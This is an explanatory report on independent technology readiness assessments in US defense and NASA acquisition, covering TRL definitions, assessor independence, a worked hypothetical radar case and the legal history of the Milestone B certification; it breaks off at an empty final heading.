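# Independent technology readiness assessments in US defense and NASA acquisition, and their use as a model for grading frontier AI

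## Readiness levels and the decisions they inform

A technology readiness assessment is a structured review of whether the new technologies in a planned system work well enough for engineers to build the system around them. NASA and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) rely on these reviews before committing large sums to a spacecraft, ship or missile. The people who run the program may do the review themselves, or outsiders may do it or check it. These arrangements could also serve as a model for grading frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

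An assessment covers only a system's critical technologies. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines a critical technology as one that is new, or has a new use, and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements within its cost and schedule. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.) The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) gives examples such as an electromagnetic catapult for aircraft carriers, a new propellant for howitzer shells, and an algorithm that merges data from several radars. It also lists commercial speech recognition software in a combat system. Such software may have worked for years in offices, but its use under combat conditions is new.

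### The nine levels

Assessors usually express their judgment as a technology readiness level (TRL), a grade from 1 to 9. Most of the examples below come from NASA's engineering rules for its projects (NASA, 2023). The first comes from *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), which described the scale for NASA.

| TRL | What developers have shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle, in published research | Measurements of how a new fiber's strength varies with temperature |
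| 2 | A possible use, still speculative | Carbon nanotube composites intended for light space structures |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment | A model of a fiber-optic gyroscope, plus experiments on feeding laser light into the fiber |
| 4 | Basic parts working together in a laboratory | A rough build of the gyroscope that measures rotation about one axis |
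| 5 | A component or rough assembly working in a relevant environment | One-meter mirrors, each standing for one petal of a six-meter telescope, at a temperature of 30 kelvin |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype of a system or subsystem working in a relevant environment | A full-scale pair of telescope mirrors with their support, under launch vibration and thermal distortion |
| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system working in its operational environment | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
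| 8 | The finished system, after qualification tests | The Cassini and Galileo spacecraft before launch |
| 9 | The finished system in successful use | The Hubble Space Telescope |

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version of the technology readiness scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989, and NASA expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s. Mankins wrote that even then the agency had used it only "on-and-off" in planning its space research. The scale moved into weapons buying after a 1999 GAO report tied immature technology to cost overruns and delays and urged wider use of the levels. The Pentagon formally endorsed them in 2001 and issued its first manual for assessments in 2003.

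A readiness level applies to one technology in one use. In NASA's example, if an engineer proposed a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells, the improved version would start at TRL 1 while the original stayed at TRL 9. Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal amounts of work. The Department of Defense warns that the effort to go from 3 to 4 may be quite different from the effort to go from 6 to 7, and NASA pairs the level with a separate estimate of how hard the next advance will be. An average of several technologies' levels therefore means very little.

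### Levels 5, 6 and 7, and the relevant environment

In practice, most arguments are about the middle of the scale, where levels differ in what the developers built and where they tested it.

At TRL 5, developers test a component or "breadboard" in a relevant environment. A breadboard is an assembly of parts that may resemble the final product only in function. At TRL 6, they test a representative model or prototype of a whole system or subsystem, still in a relevant environment. The model or prototype has to be near the intended design in performance, weight and volume. At TRL 7, a prototype at or near the planned operational system has to work in the operational environment, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or space.

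Much therefore depends on how "relevant" is defined. The Department of Defense defines a relevant environment as a test setting that simulates both the most important and the most stressing aspects of operational use. NASA defines it as the specific subset of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical risks in the final product's performance. NASA's definition has a slightly different emphasis, because it encourages the assessor to pick out the conditions that threaten the particular technology. The department also asks for stressing conditions that represent the full spectrum of intended uses, so a few demonstrations under favorable conditions are not enough. However, it lets a developer test the important uses and extend the results to the others by accepted methods of analysis.

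The test needed to reach a given technology readiness level (TRL) depends on how the technology might fail. For a missile's guidance sensor, the Department of Defense accepts that a test from a tower may be enough for TRL 5 if the tower gives the right viewpoint and distance to the target and motion does not matter. Motion nearly always matters to a missile, so the sensor is normally flown on an aircraft to reach TRL 5 and on a prototype or substitute missile to reach TRL 6. A fuze can reach TRL 6 only in flight, because the test has to include the mechanism that arms it.

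Mankins described a harder case, a space radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Weightlessness, vacuum and temperature act on it together, and no ground facility reproduces the combination, so space is the only relevant environment and even TRL 6 requires a flight. He wrote that TRL 6 costs a fraction as much as TRL 7 if a ground test is enough, but nearly as much if a flight is needed. A program short of money therefore has an incentive to conclude that a ground test is enough.

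For software, the conditions that matter are the other systems, the data and the people around it, not temperature or vibration. At TRL 5, the Department of Defense expects the code to run on processors like those in the field, with simulated connections to existing systems, and the architecture to be detailed enough to show every element that affects the critical software. At TRL 6, a laboratory prototype, partly integrated with existing systems, must handle realistic problems at full scale in an "end-to-end" relevant environment. At TRL 7, the software must perform acceptably under operational load, with real users, security constraints, communication delays and limited bandwidth. The department counts congested and hostile networks among the conditions for both relevant and operational environments, so there is only a weak case that software run solely on a quiet laboratory network has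 been tested in either.

### Milestones and key decision points

Officials want these grades because they have to decide, at set points, whether a program may continue. A major Pentagon program normally passes three such points, and the official who decides at each is called the milestone decision authority. Milestone A follows a study of possible solutions and begins a phase in which the program matures its technology and reduces risk. By Milestone A, the program should already have identified its critical technologies and assessed them once. Milestone B lets the program enter engineering and manufacturing development, when contractors turn a preliminary design into a complete one that a factory can produce. Milestone C lets production begin. *TMaF Overview* (2025), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, gives TRL 6 or higher as the expected maturity at Milestone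 B. The Department of Defense looks for TRL 7 at Milestone C.

NASA's handbook divides a project into lettered phases: concept studies (Pre-Phase A), concept and technology development (A), preliminary design and technology completion (B), final design and fabrication (C), assembly, test and launch (D), operations (E), and closeout (F). A key decision point separates each phase from the next and takes the letter of the phase it opens. NASA's *General FAQs* defines it as the point at which a Decision Authority determines whether the project is ready to progress. NASA introduced these points after criticism from GAO and other independent reviewers. NASA's *7120.5D*, a digest of the rules for Goddard Space Flight Center staff, says the aim was to "force a conscious decision" by management. Key Decision Point C, the counterpart of Milestone B, follows the preliminary design review, which checks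 whether the early design meets its requirements at acceptable risk. NASA commits itself to a cost and a schedule at Key Decision Point C.

These two decisions matter more than the ones around them, mainly because of what officials can still change. Before full development, according to GAO, a manager with an immature technology can switch to an alternative, ask users to relax a requirement, or keep working on it. Each of these costs far more afterwards, because engineers have designed other parts of the system to fit the technology, contractors have hired people, and a failure in one component forces several teams to redesign their work. GAO also describes a technology in product development as past the stage of science and technology funding and dependent on ordinary engineering to finish it. Ordinary engineering is not well suited to finishing an invention. NASA has an extra reason for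 care because it often builds only one of a system, so product development may be the last phase before operation, with no production decision at which to catch a mistake.

An earlier Department of Defense manual, the *Technology Readiness Assessment Deskbook*, stated that programs that enter this phase with immature technologies "will incur cost growth and schedule slippage". "Will" is too strong, because this can only be a tendency, but GAO's 1999 report also linked immature technologies to these problems.

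There is less agreement on how mature a technology should be at each stage. GAO wants at least TRL 6 and preferably TRL 7 before product development starts, and holds that a project below TRL 7 at its preliminary design review lacks a solid technical basis for its design. The Pentagon asks for TRL 7 only at Milestone C, one phase later. A technology at TRL 6 can therefore satisfy the Pentagon but fall short of GAO's preferred level. Cost probably explains part of the difference, since Mankins estimated that reaching TRL 7 costs a significant fraction of what it costs to build the actual system.

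### A radar component, graded twice

Two competent people can differ widely over the same results, as an invented case illustrates. A company is developing a radar for a patrol aircraft. The critical technology is a new module that transmits and receives the signal, and the finished antenna will hold 1,000 of them. The radar must detect a certain target at 150 km despite equipment bay temperatures of up to 70 °C, airframe vibration and enemy jamming. The company reports five results.

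| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Panel of 50 modules in an echo-free chamber at 25 °C, with a laboratory cooler | Required power and sensitivity for 40 hours |
| Same panel in a heat chamber, up to 55 °C | Transmitted power 6% lower at 55 °C |
| One module on a vibration table, switched off | No damage after two hours |
| Panel on a tower in clear weather, no jamming | Steady track of a cooperating aircraft out to 16 km, as the company's computer model had predicted |
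| Computer model of the full antenna at 25 °C | Detection at 155 km |

The developer assigns TRL 6. The panel has every type of component that the full antenna will have, but fewer of each, so it is a representative model of a subsystem. Heat, vibration and a live target are the conditions that matter. The performance model correctly predicted the tower result, so it is an accepted method for extending the test results to the full antenna.

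A sceptical reviewer accepts every number in the table and assigns TRL 5. She argues that fifty modules on a laboratory cooler count as a component, because the hard problem is getting heat out of a thousand modules packed together behind an aircraft's skin. Nobody has run the panel above 55 °C, shaken a module with the power on, or operated it near an active jammer.

The tests stopped at 55 °C, so they don't show whether the radar would meet its 150 km range requirement at 70 °C. Other things being equal, a radar's range varies with the fourth root of its transmitted power. The predicted range is 155 km, and (150/155)⁴ is about 0.88, so the radar can lose roughly 12% of its power before it misses the requirement. It lost 6% between 25 and 55 °C. If the loss continues at the same rate, it reaches 9% at 70 °C, the range is about 151 km, and the radar passes. If the loss steepens and reaches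 15%, the range is about 149 km and the radar fails.

The reviewer has the stronger case because the tests left out the conditions in which the module might fail to meet the requirement. But a little more evidence could change that. If the company had measured a closely related module at 70 °C and the results had followed the straight line, the objection about temperature would be much weaker. The main dispute would then be whether a panel of 50 is a subsystem, which no definition settles. The Department of Defense concedes that its definitions "often fail to account for all situations" and calls the environment perhaps the hardest part to interpret. When a result does not match the wording of a level, the Department tells the assessor to judge whether the accomplishment is equivalent.

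### Grading, certifying and approving

The radar program may continue even if the reviewer's grade stands, because assigning a level is only one of three acts that people often confuse with one another.

Grading is a technical judgment about one technology, made in the Pentagon's process by a team of subject experts. Certifying is a formal statement by an accountable official that a threshold has been met. Until December 2024, the milestone decision authority for a major defense acquisition program had to certify before Milestone B that the program's technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment, which the Pentagon equated with TRL 6. The research and engineering office advised on whether the technology met that standard, using the experts' report as part of its evidence. Congress then replaced the certification requirement with a list of factors to consider. Approving is the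 decision to let the program proceed and spend money, and it depends on cost, schedule, military need and many other factors as well as maturity.

A program can be approved with immature technology or refused despite mature technology. Under the old rule, the decision authority could waive the certification if requiring it would hinder critical national security objectives, though the Department of Defense expected to grant such waivers "only in extraordinary circumstances". With a waiver, the radar could have entered development at TRL 5 even though everyone knew its grade. An official could also certify a set of mature technologies and then refuse the program because it cost too much. The judgment of readiness is harder to distinguish from the approval at NASA, where, by the agency's definitions, the same Decision Authority determines a project's readiness and authorizes the next phase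 at a single event. You therefore cannot tell what anyone thought of a project's technology just from knowing that it passed a key decision point.

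## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor's independence depends on more than who employs her. Suppose the sceptical reviewer of the patrol radar works for a university and has never met the program manager. If the program manager picked her from a list, showed her the chamber and tower results but not the heat-chamber results, and can rewrite her report before the decision authority reads it, the decision authority can learn much less from her grade.

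An assessor can be independent in some ways and not in others. Who appoints and pays her affects what she stands to gain from a particular answer. What she can find out depends on who chooses what she examines and who controls her access to the evidence. The effect of her judgment depends on who can edit the report, who receives it and whether anyone must act on it. Strictly speaking, a duty to act concerns influence rather than independence, but a report that officials can ignore offers little protection, even if its author is independent.

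The choice of what to examine can determine the result before grading starts. The Navy assessed its Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine in 2015, and GAO later found that the Navy had left several technologies off its list of critical technologies and so understated the program's technical risk. An honest team could have graded everything on that list correctly and still misinformed Congress about the risk.

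### The Pentagon's definition and GAO's criterion

The Department of Defense's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment Execution Guidance* (2020) sets three conditions for independence. Assessors must be "not obligated to the program under assessment", outside the direct chain of command from the program to the milestone decision authority, and free from organizational or personal conflicts of interest. The conditions apply to the team's leader and every member. When a military service runs the review, they also apply to the organization that conducts it. People who don't meet the conditions may still advise or play a limited role, provided they don't unduly influence the outcome.

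The obligation rule excludes the program's own staff and contractors. The chain-of-command rule excludes people who did not work on the radar but are responsible for it, such as an executive who supervises the program manager. The conflict rule has to cover everyone else, including a reviewer who owns shares in the radar company and a laboratory that has a rival radar to sell.

All three conditions concern the assessor's ties. The department's procedure separately covers who sets the scope and who can edit the report. For example, the program manager sees a preliminary report and can correct factual errors. *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a companion instruction from the Department of Defense, requires the official who approves an assessment to be outside the program's chain of command as well. It also sets a broader test for the separate teams that take part in a program's technical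 reviews, whose members must be free of "organizational, professional, and relational influences" from the program office. That test would plausibly exclude an old friend of the program manager, whom the three-part definition might allow.

GAO applies its criterion to the assessment rather than the assessor. In GAO's view, an objective assessment is based on relevant and trustworthy data, and the judgments made in planning and carrying it out are free from internal and external bias or influence. GAO asks for an independent team, but it also wants the team to verify that the test article and test environment were acceptable, and the report to include management's written response, including any dissent. A team with no ties to the program would still fail GAO's criterion if it accepted the contractor's summary of the tests without checking it.

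GAO's criterion is closer to what a decision authority wants, but it's harder to check. An organization chart is enough to confirm that an engineer is outside a chain of command, but no one, perhaps not even the engineer herself, can confirm that she is free from bias. GAO partly makes up for this by asking for signed statements of independence and for biographies that let a reader judge the team.

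### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have drawn finer distinctions. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers verification (checking that a product matches its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). Its 2004 edition divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005).

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools where they can, and they test any tool they share with the developer, in case an error in the tool hides an error in the software.
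- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organization separate from both the developer and the program's management. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report to both groups at once without needing the developer's approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organization controls the checkers' budget, so the developer can't divert their money or threaten to.

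IEEE (2025) has since issued a newer edition, but the distinction remains in use. The software assurance standard reproduced in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* (IV&V is independent verification and validation) has the same three parts in nearly the same words. In the radar case, technical independence would require the reviewer to test the company's performance model before relying on it to extend the tower result from 16 km to 150 km.

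IEEE also graded five common arrangements on each part.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the firm managing the whole development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
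| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where an error could cost lives or the whole mission.

These grades involve judgment too. A National Academies committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software argued in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* that the modified form does not give complete technical independence, because the checkers take their direction and funding from the same organization as the developers. The committee also described a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director. But the office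 was not financially independent, because the program paid for part of its checking, which an organization chart would not show.

### Four hard cases

**An expert whom the program manager selects** can meet all three of the Pentagon's conditions, because none of them covers selection. GAO accepts the practice. It notes that assessment teams are "usually recruited by the program manager" or by other decision-making authorities, but it wants the planning documents to show how each member was selected. She would fail IEEE's managerial test if she also worked under the program manager's direction.

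The choice of experts can distort the result even if every expert is sincere. Suppose half of all qualified experts would give the radar TRL 6 and half would give it TRL 5. A majority of a randomly drawn panel of three would favor TRL 6 half the time. If the program manager knows the field well enough that each person he picks has an 80% chance of favoring TRL 6, the majority would favor it about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Signed statements of independence would not prevent this, because all three panelists could sign them truthfully.

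**An engineer from the same service but another office** passes the Pentagon's test as long as his office is outside the direct chain of command, even though his promotion may depend on a service that badly wants the radar. The Department of Defense relies on such people because it has the services assess some of their own major programs. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Independent Technical Assessment Guidebook* (2022), the service's engineering offices help choose the team's leader and assemble the team, and a headquarters engineering office signs the report. For selected programs, the Pentagon's research and engineering office must also approve the report.

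An assessor can belong to the same military service as the program and still be independent. One naval laboratory wrote software for the Trident submarine program and another checked it, and the National Academies committee counted this as the classical form of independence. A useful test is to find the most junior official whom both the engineer and the program manager report to, and ask how much that official wants the program to go ahead.

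A contractor who hopes for later work is not yet under an obligation, and IEEE's financial test protects only the budget for the present job. This case is therefore left to the Pentagon's rule on conflicts of interest, which should cover it if the program office will award the later work. If a different office hires reviewers and values strict ones, the same hope could make the contractor more careful. Economists have studied incentives of this kind in experiments with auditors.

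Some NASA contracts let a software developer choose the firm that will verify its software, and that firm then works under contract to the developer, not NASA. This makes it harder for NASA to learn what the firm has found or how good its work is. NASA's remedy is a surveillance team that attends meetings between the two companies, asks for the findings and passes concerns to NASA. The team normally does no technical analysis of its own, so it can expose a poor relationship between the companies more easily than an error the firm missed.

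The definitions differ most on a retired specialist who once built the technology. GAO says retired personnel may serve on an independent team. The specialist has no boss in the chain of command and, unless he consults or owns stock, no obvious financial interest, so he probably passes the Pentagon's test too. The Department of the Air Force advises against members "currently or recently employed" by the program, which suggests that a few years away would be enough. IEEE's technical test excludes him permanently because he took part in the development.

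IEEE's rule fits this case best. The main worry is that the retired specialist still shares the assumptions that led the designers to overlook something. But he may also know better than anyone where the modules used to fail, so the panel should question him at length without giving him a vote.

### The argument for outside assessors

The general argument has three premises: the program gains from a high grade, the evidence leaves room for judgment, and an outsider lacks the insider's motive to exercise that judgment in the program's favor. If all three are true, an outsider's grade should be less inflated than an insider's.

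The premise that programs gain from overrating their technology is well supported. GAO observes that program managers may accept immature technology because they need its promised performance to win funding, and that contractors may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before a contract award. A program also suffers if its radar fails later, but the funding decision comes first and the failure may fall to another manager. GAO also calls optimism "pervasive" in acquisition programs, and a manager who sincerely overrates his technology makes the same error as one who exaggerates.

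An assessor's independence is valuable when the evidence leaves room for judgment, as in the radar dispute, where both sides accepted the same measurements and still disagreed. It adds much less when a test has a clear pass mark and anyone can repeat it, although someone still has to choose the test.

The premise about the outsider's motive is the weakest. Someone with no stake in this program may have a stake in a competing one, and a reviewer who gets blamed for failures but never for delays has a reason to grade too low. So the argument supports using assessors who have nothing to gain from any particular grade, and being outside the program is only a rough sign of that.

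### Whether outsiders know enough

The most serious objection to outside assessors is that they know less than the developers, so their grades can be unbiased but wrong. The people who built the radar know which tests were easy and which parts gave trouble. Another objection came from Air Force representatives, who told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. IEEE accepts internal checking when the staff's existing knowledge matters more than objectivity.

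Some invented numbers show when the objection succeeds. Suppose the radar's true range at 70 °C is 149 km, just short of the required 150 km. Insiders overestimate it by 4 km on average, with a standard deviation of 3 km. Outsiders have no bias but know less, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 6 km. A single insider's typical error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 km, smaller than a single outsider's 6 km.

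With four assessors, the outsiders become more accurate than the insiders. Averaging four outsiders halves their scatter to 3 km, while four insiders still have a typical error of √(4² + 1.5²), or about 4.3 km, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that they share. The insiders' average also tends towards 153 km, which would pass the radar. This calculation assumes that the outsiders' mistakes are unrelated. If all four work from the same selective briefing, their mistakes will be related, so a larger panel will help less and access to the evidence can matter more than the panel's size. A selective briefing is a real risk because GAO describes independent teams as typically working from source documents that the program manager provides.

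A panel of outsiders can still draw on the insiders' knowledge, though the objection also assumes it can't. GAO suggests having program staff attend as observers, because much of the value lies in the detailed discussion that leads to a grade. The Department of Defense wants team members who have worked in the area they evaluate and can judge actual performance data, and a leader who either knows the program or has time set aside to learn about it. If qualified outsiders are scarce, GAO would let less independent experts do the assessment and have a separate board review their methods and findings.

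Familiarity with a technology can also mislead an assessor. The Army began developing the Crusader, a field artillery system, in 1994, and GAO found in 2002 that the Army had overestimated the maturity of its critical technologies. The Defense Department saw the Army's long experience with certain technologies as one reason the Army had failed to identify all the critical ones.

The objection is strongest for very new technologies, because almost everyone who understands them works for the developer or a competitor. A review board is then only second best, since its members may not understand enough to notice what the experts left out.

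### Questions to put to each arrangement

- Who appoints the assessors, and can that person drop them next time?
- Who pays them, and who could offer them later work?
- Who decides which technologies and tests they examine?
- Can they get the original test data and question the engineers without the program manager's permission?
- Who can change the report, and does the assessors' own version survive?
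- Who receives the report, and does anyone outside the program see it before it is final?
- Must the decision authority follow the findings, answer them in writing or only consider them?
- Do the assessors understand the technology well enough to notice a missing test?

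## The Milestone B technology test in US law

The effect of an assessor's finding depends on what the law requires the decision authority to do with it. Congress changed that requirement for Milestone B several times between 2006 and December 2024, when it repealed the certification. The Department of Defense must still conduct or approve an independent assessment before Milestone B, but the section of law that governs the decision no longer mentions the assessment.

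That section is in title 10 of the U.S. Code, which contains federal statutes on the armed forces. Its number has changed twice. Congress added the Milestone B rule in January 2006 as section 2366a. In October 2008 it swapped the numbers of the Milestone A and Milestone B rules, so Milestone A became 2366a and Milestone B became 2366b. An act of January 2021 renumbered the Milestone B rule as section 4252. A citation to "2366a" could therefore refer to either milestone, depending on its date.

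### The certification, 2006 to 2009

Under the first version, a major program could not pass Milestone B until the decision authority certified, among other things, that "the technology in the program has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". Congress did not require an independent assessor, or anyone else, to examine the technology first. The Pentagon's own manuals called for readiness assessments, but the department could change those manuals at any time. Under the statute, an official could have certified the patrol radar based on the developer's own TRL 6 rating.

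The wording also did not mention readiness levels. The department equated the test with TRL 6. This reading made the test stricter, because a component at TRL 5 has, by definition, also worked in a relevant environment. An official who read the statute literally could have argued that a TRL 5 radar module satisfied it.

### The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of May 2009 kept the certification but required the decision authority to base the finding on "an independent review and assessment by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering". The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016) record this wording.

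The director gained power mainly because the review had to come first. Milestone B required a certification or a waiver, and a proper certification required a review. A program manager without a waiver therefore had to give the director's staff something to review before development could start. The director did not gain a veto, because the decision authority still made the finding. If the director judged a radar immature, the decision authority could disagree, but would then have to sign a certificate supposedly based on a review that had reached the opposite conclusion.

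The other way out was the waiver for critical national security objectives. The decision authority had to send Congress's defense committees the waiver and his reasons within 30 days. The 2009 act added two continuing costs:

- The decision authority had to review the program at least once a year until it met the requirements he had waived.
- Every budget request and performance report on the program had to "prominently and clearly indicate" that it had not fully met the certification requirements.

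The label in each year's budget request was probably more unpleasant for a program, because it gave Congress a reason to ask about the radar every year, whereas a waiver reported once was easy to forget. The law also barred the decision authority from delegating the certification or the waiver, so a senior official could not have a subordinate sign an awkward one.

In January 2011 Congress changed the assessor's title from director to Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering but left the duty the same. In January 2013 it required the assistant secretary to consult the deputy assistant secretary for developmental test and evaluation.

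Congress's November 2015 rewrite of the law shows how seriously it then took technology. The decision authority had to certify only that the program was highly likely to accomplish its mission and that its technology had passed the relevant-environment test. A written determination was enough for a dozen other matters, including affordability and funding.

### A required assessment replaces a named office, 2016

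The defense authorization act of December 2016 removed the reference to the assistant secretary from the certification requirement. (Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year and makes most changes to these rules through it.) The certification now had to be based on an independent review and technical risk assessment under a new section, 2448b, now 10 U.S.C. 4272. The Secretary of Defense had to conduct or approve that assessment.

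This change weakened the assessor in one respect. Between 2009 and 2016, a specific office had to do the review, so the department couldn't look for a more agreeable one. After 2016, the Secretary could choose who did it or approve an assessment by someone else, including engineers from the military service that wanted the program. The assessment's independence then depended on the department's own guidance.

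The same act made the assessor more influential in another respect, because it put her findings before Congress. Within 15 days of Milestone B approval, the decision authority had to send the defense committees a short summary report. The report had to list any critical technology that had not been successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment, first according to the military service and then according to the independent assessment. If the Air Force thought the radar module was ready and the independent team did not, the committees could see the disagreement within about two weeks of approval. Under the 2015 text, Congress had received the certifications only with the program's first regular acquisition report after certification.

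Congress seems to have required the list of undemonstrated technologies because it expected some programs to pass Milestone B without demonstrated technology and wanted to know which ones. If every certificate had been right and no program had needed a waiver, the list would have contained only manufacturing processes, because the decision authority must certify that the technology has been demonstrated.

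### The repeal of December 2024

Section 807 of the act of December 23, 2024 (Public Law 118-159) removed both certifications, the waiver, the budget label and the bar on delegation. The heading of section 4252 changed from "certification required before Milestone B approval" to "factors to be considered before Milestone B approval".

The decision authority must now "ensure" three things: that there is enough information about the program to warrant starting development, that cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance have been traded off appropriately, and that there are sound plans for reaching production. The authority also has a weaker duty, to confirm that listed factors "were considered in the decision". The 2024 act listed 15 factors, the second of which was the old technology test, almost word for word.

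The better reading is that the decision authority must consider whether the technology has been demonstrated, but may approve the program even if it has not. Because the factor is still worded as a statement of fact, somebody could argue that demonstration remains mandatory, since an official cannot consider the fact that the technology "has been demonstrated" if it has not. This argument is hard to accept because Congress used "ensure" in the same section for the results it insisted on, and technology is not among them. Also, if demonstration were still mandatory, repealing the waiver would have made the law stricter than before, with no exception even for an urgent military need, although the amendment was meant to simplify approvals.

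Removing the ban on delegation probably matters less than it seems, because the decision authority must still issue a written record of the decision, and the section defines that record as a document he signs.

### One radar under four versions of the law

The patrol radar example shows how much the verb matters. Suppose the sceptical reviewer's TRL 5 grade stands, the decision authority accepts it, and the department still treats TRL 6 as the test.

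| Period | What the decision authority must do | Route to Milestone B at TRL 5 | What Congress receives without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | Certify that the technology has been demonstrated | Waiver | The waiver and reasons, within 30 days |
| 2009–2016 | Certify it on the basis of a review by the research and engineering office | Waiver, with yearly reviews | The waiver and reasons, then a label in budget documents |
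| 2016–2024 | Certify it on the basis of a risk assessment that the Secretary conducts or approves | Waiver, with yearly reviews | The same, plus a summary within 15 days that names the radar module |
| Since December 2024 | Confirm that the factor was considered | Ordinary approval | A written record within 15 days, which need not name the module |

The certification is a statement of fact, so a decision authority who accepts the TRL 5 grade cannot truthfully sign it, no matter how badly the Air Force needs the aircraft or how small he thinks the remaining risk is. He can wait for the test at 70 °C, ask the company to use an older module, or seek a waiver and accept the consequences.

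The phrase "on the basis of" also requires the decision authority to base the certificate on evidence from the review. If the radar had reached TRL 7 but the required review had never taken place, the certificate would have been true but still improper. If the decision authority disagreed with the reviewer's grade, perhaps because he thought a panel of 50 modules was a fair model of the full antenna, he could still certify. But he would have to start from the reviewer's evidence and explain why it supported a different answer. He also had to keep records of his reasons, and the defense committees could ask for an explanation.

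A duty to consider a factor is much easier to meet. If the decision authority reads that the radar is at TRL 5 and decides that the need for the aircraft outweighs the risk, he can truthfully sign a record saying that he considered the factor. His legal position would be the same if the finding were TRL 3. He would break this part of the law only if he ignored the question or falsely claimed to have considered it.

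In practice, the old law and the new one differ less than this suggests. A decision authority who wanted to proceed in 2015 could have adopted the developer's interpretation of the radar tests and certified TRL 6 in good faith. Certification constrained officials tightly only when the evidence was clear, and programs and reviewers tend to argue when it is ambiguous.

The reviewer can still make one good legal argument, which is that without a test at 70 °C the decision authority lacks information about a requirement, whatever the module's grade. The decision authority must ensure that information about the program is "sufficient to warrant" entry into development. But the decision authority also decides what counts as sufficient, and Congress set no threshold.

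### The assessment that remains

The requirement for an independent technical risk assessment survived the repeal. Section 4272 of the U.S. Code, *Independent technical risk assessments*, requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct or approve one for every major defense acquisition program before three decisions: Milestone B, low-rate initial production (the first small batches) and full-rate production. The Secretary may also order one at any other time. Each assessment must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that has not been successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment, and the section provides no waiver. In principle, then, an assessment must still record that the radar module is immature before the decision authority approves the program.

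The law is weak on how the assessment must be used. Until 2024, the Milestone B section required the decision authority to use it. That reference has been removed, and section 4272 doesn't require the decision authority to read the assessment, respond to it or send it to Congress. Section 4272 also doesn't define "independent", and it leaves the conduct and approval of assessments to guidance from the Secretary. A sensible official would read an assessment that the department had paid for, but it would be hard to show that one who didn't had broken either section, provided he considered the technology in some other way.

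Cost estimates have kept a stronger link to an outside official than technology assessments have. The fourth factor on the 2024 list refers to reasonable cost and schedule estimates developed "with the concurrence of the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation", whose Pentagon office checks the cost of programs. This too is only a factor to consider, but it names an official whose agreement the decision authority should look for, which the technology factor does not.

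In section 806 of the 2024 act, Congress also removed from section 4272 the requirement that the department carry out an assessment before Milestone A. The assessment was meant to identify technologies and manufacturing processes "that need to be matured", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. This is a loss, because at Milestone A the radar company could still have planned a 70 °C test or kept an older module in reserve at little cost. The Secretary can still order an early assessment, so how much is lost depends on how often he does.

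Congress can find out about immature technology, but it has to know what to ask for. The decision authority must send the defense committees his written record within 15 days of approval, and any of those committees can demand an explanation or the underlying documents. Under the 2016 rules, the committees would have received the name of the radar module without asking. Now they might receive a record with nothing about the module except that the decision authority had considered the technology.

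The program manager must also notify the decision authority immediately if a problem after approval, such as the module failing at 70 °C, alters the substantive basis for the decision. The decision authority may then rescind Milestone B approval but doesn't have to, as under the old law.

### The acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a copy of section 4252 from April 2026, records one change from the fiscal 2026 act, which the President signed on December 18, 2025. Congress deleted the factor about the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a military body that reviews what new systems need to do, leaving 14 factors instead of 15. The technology factor is still second. A copy of section 4272 checked on August 12, 2026, lists no amendment later than the 2024 act.

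A different part of the fiscal 2026 act may matter more. Both sections apply only to major defense acquisition programs, and section 1804 raised the dollar thresholds that define them. Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, expects fewer programs to face the stricter requirements as a result. Congress did not amend section 4272, but the section no longer requires an independent risk assessment for programs that fall just below the new thresholds.

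Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act by early October 2026, so it had changed neither section. In *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, the trade newspaper Defense Daily reported that work on a negotiated text was still under way. The version that the House Armed Services Committee reported in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section 131 headed "Limitation on construction of Battleship pending certification on technology readiness levels". Less than two years after Congress dropped the general certification, the committee proposed one for a single ship, this time with readiness levels in the heading. Although it is only a proposal, it suggests that legislators still find a certificate useful when they are worried about a particular program.

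### The case for the repeal and the case against it

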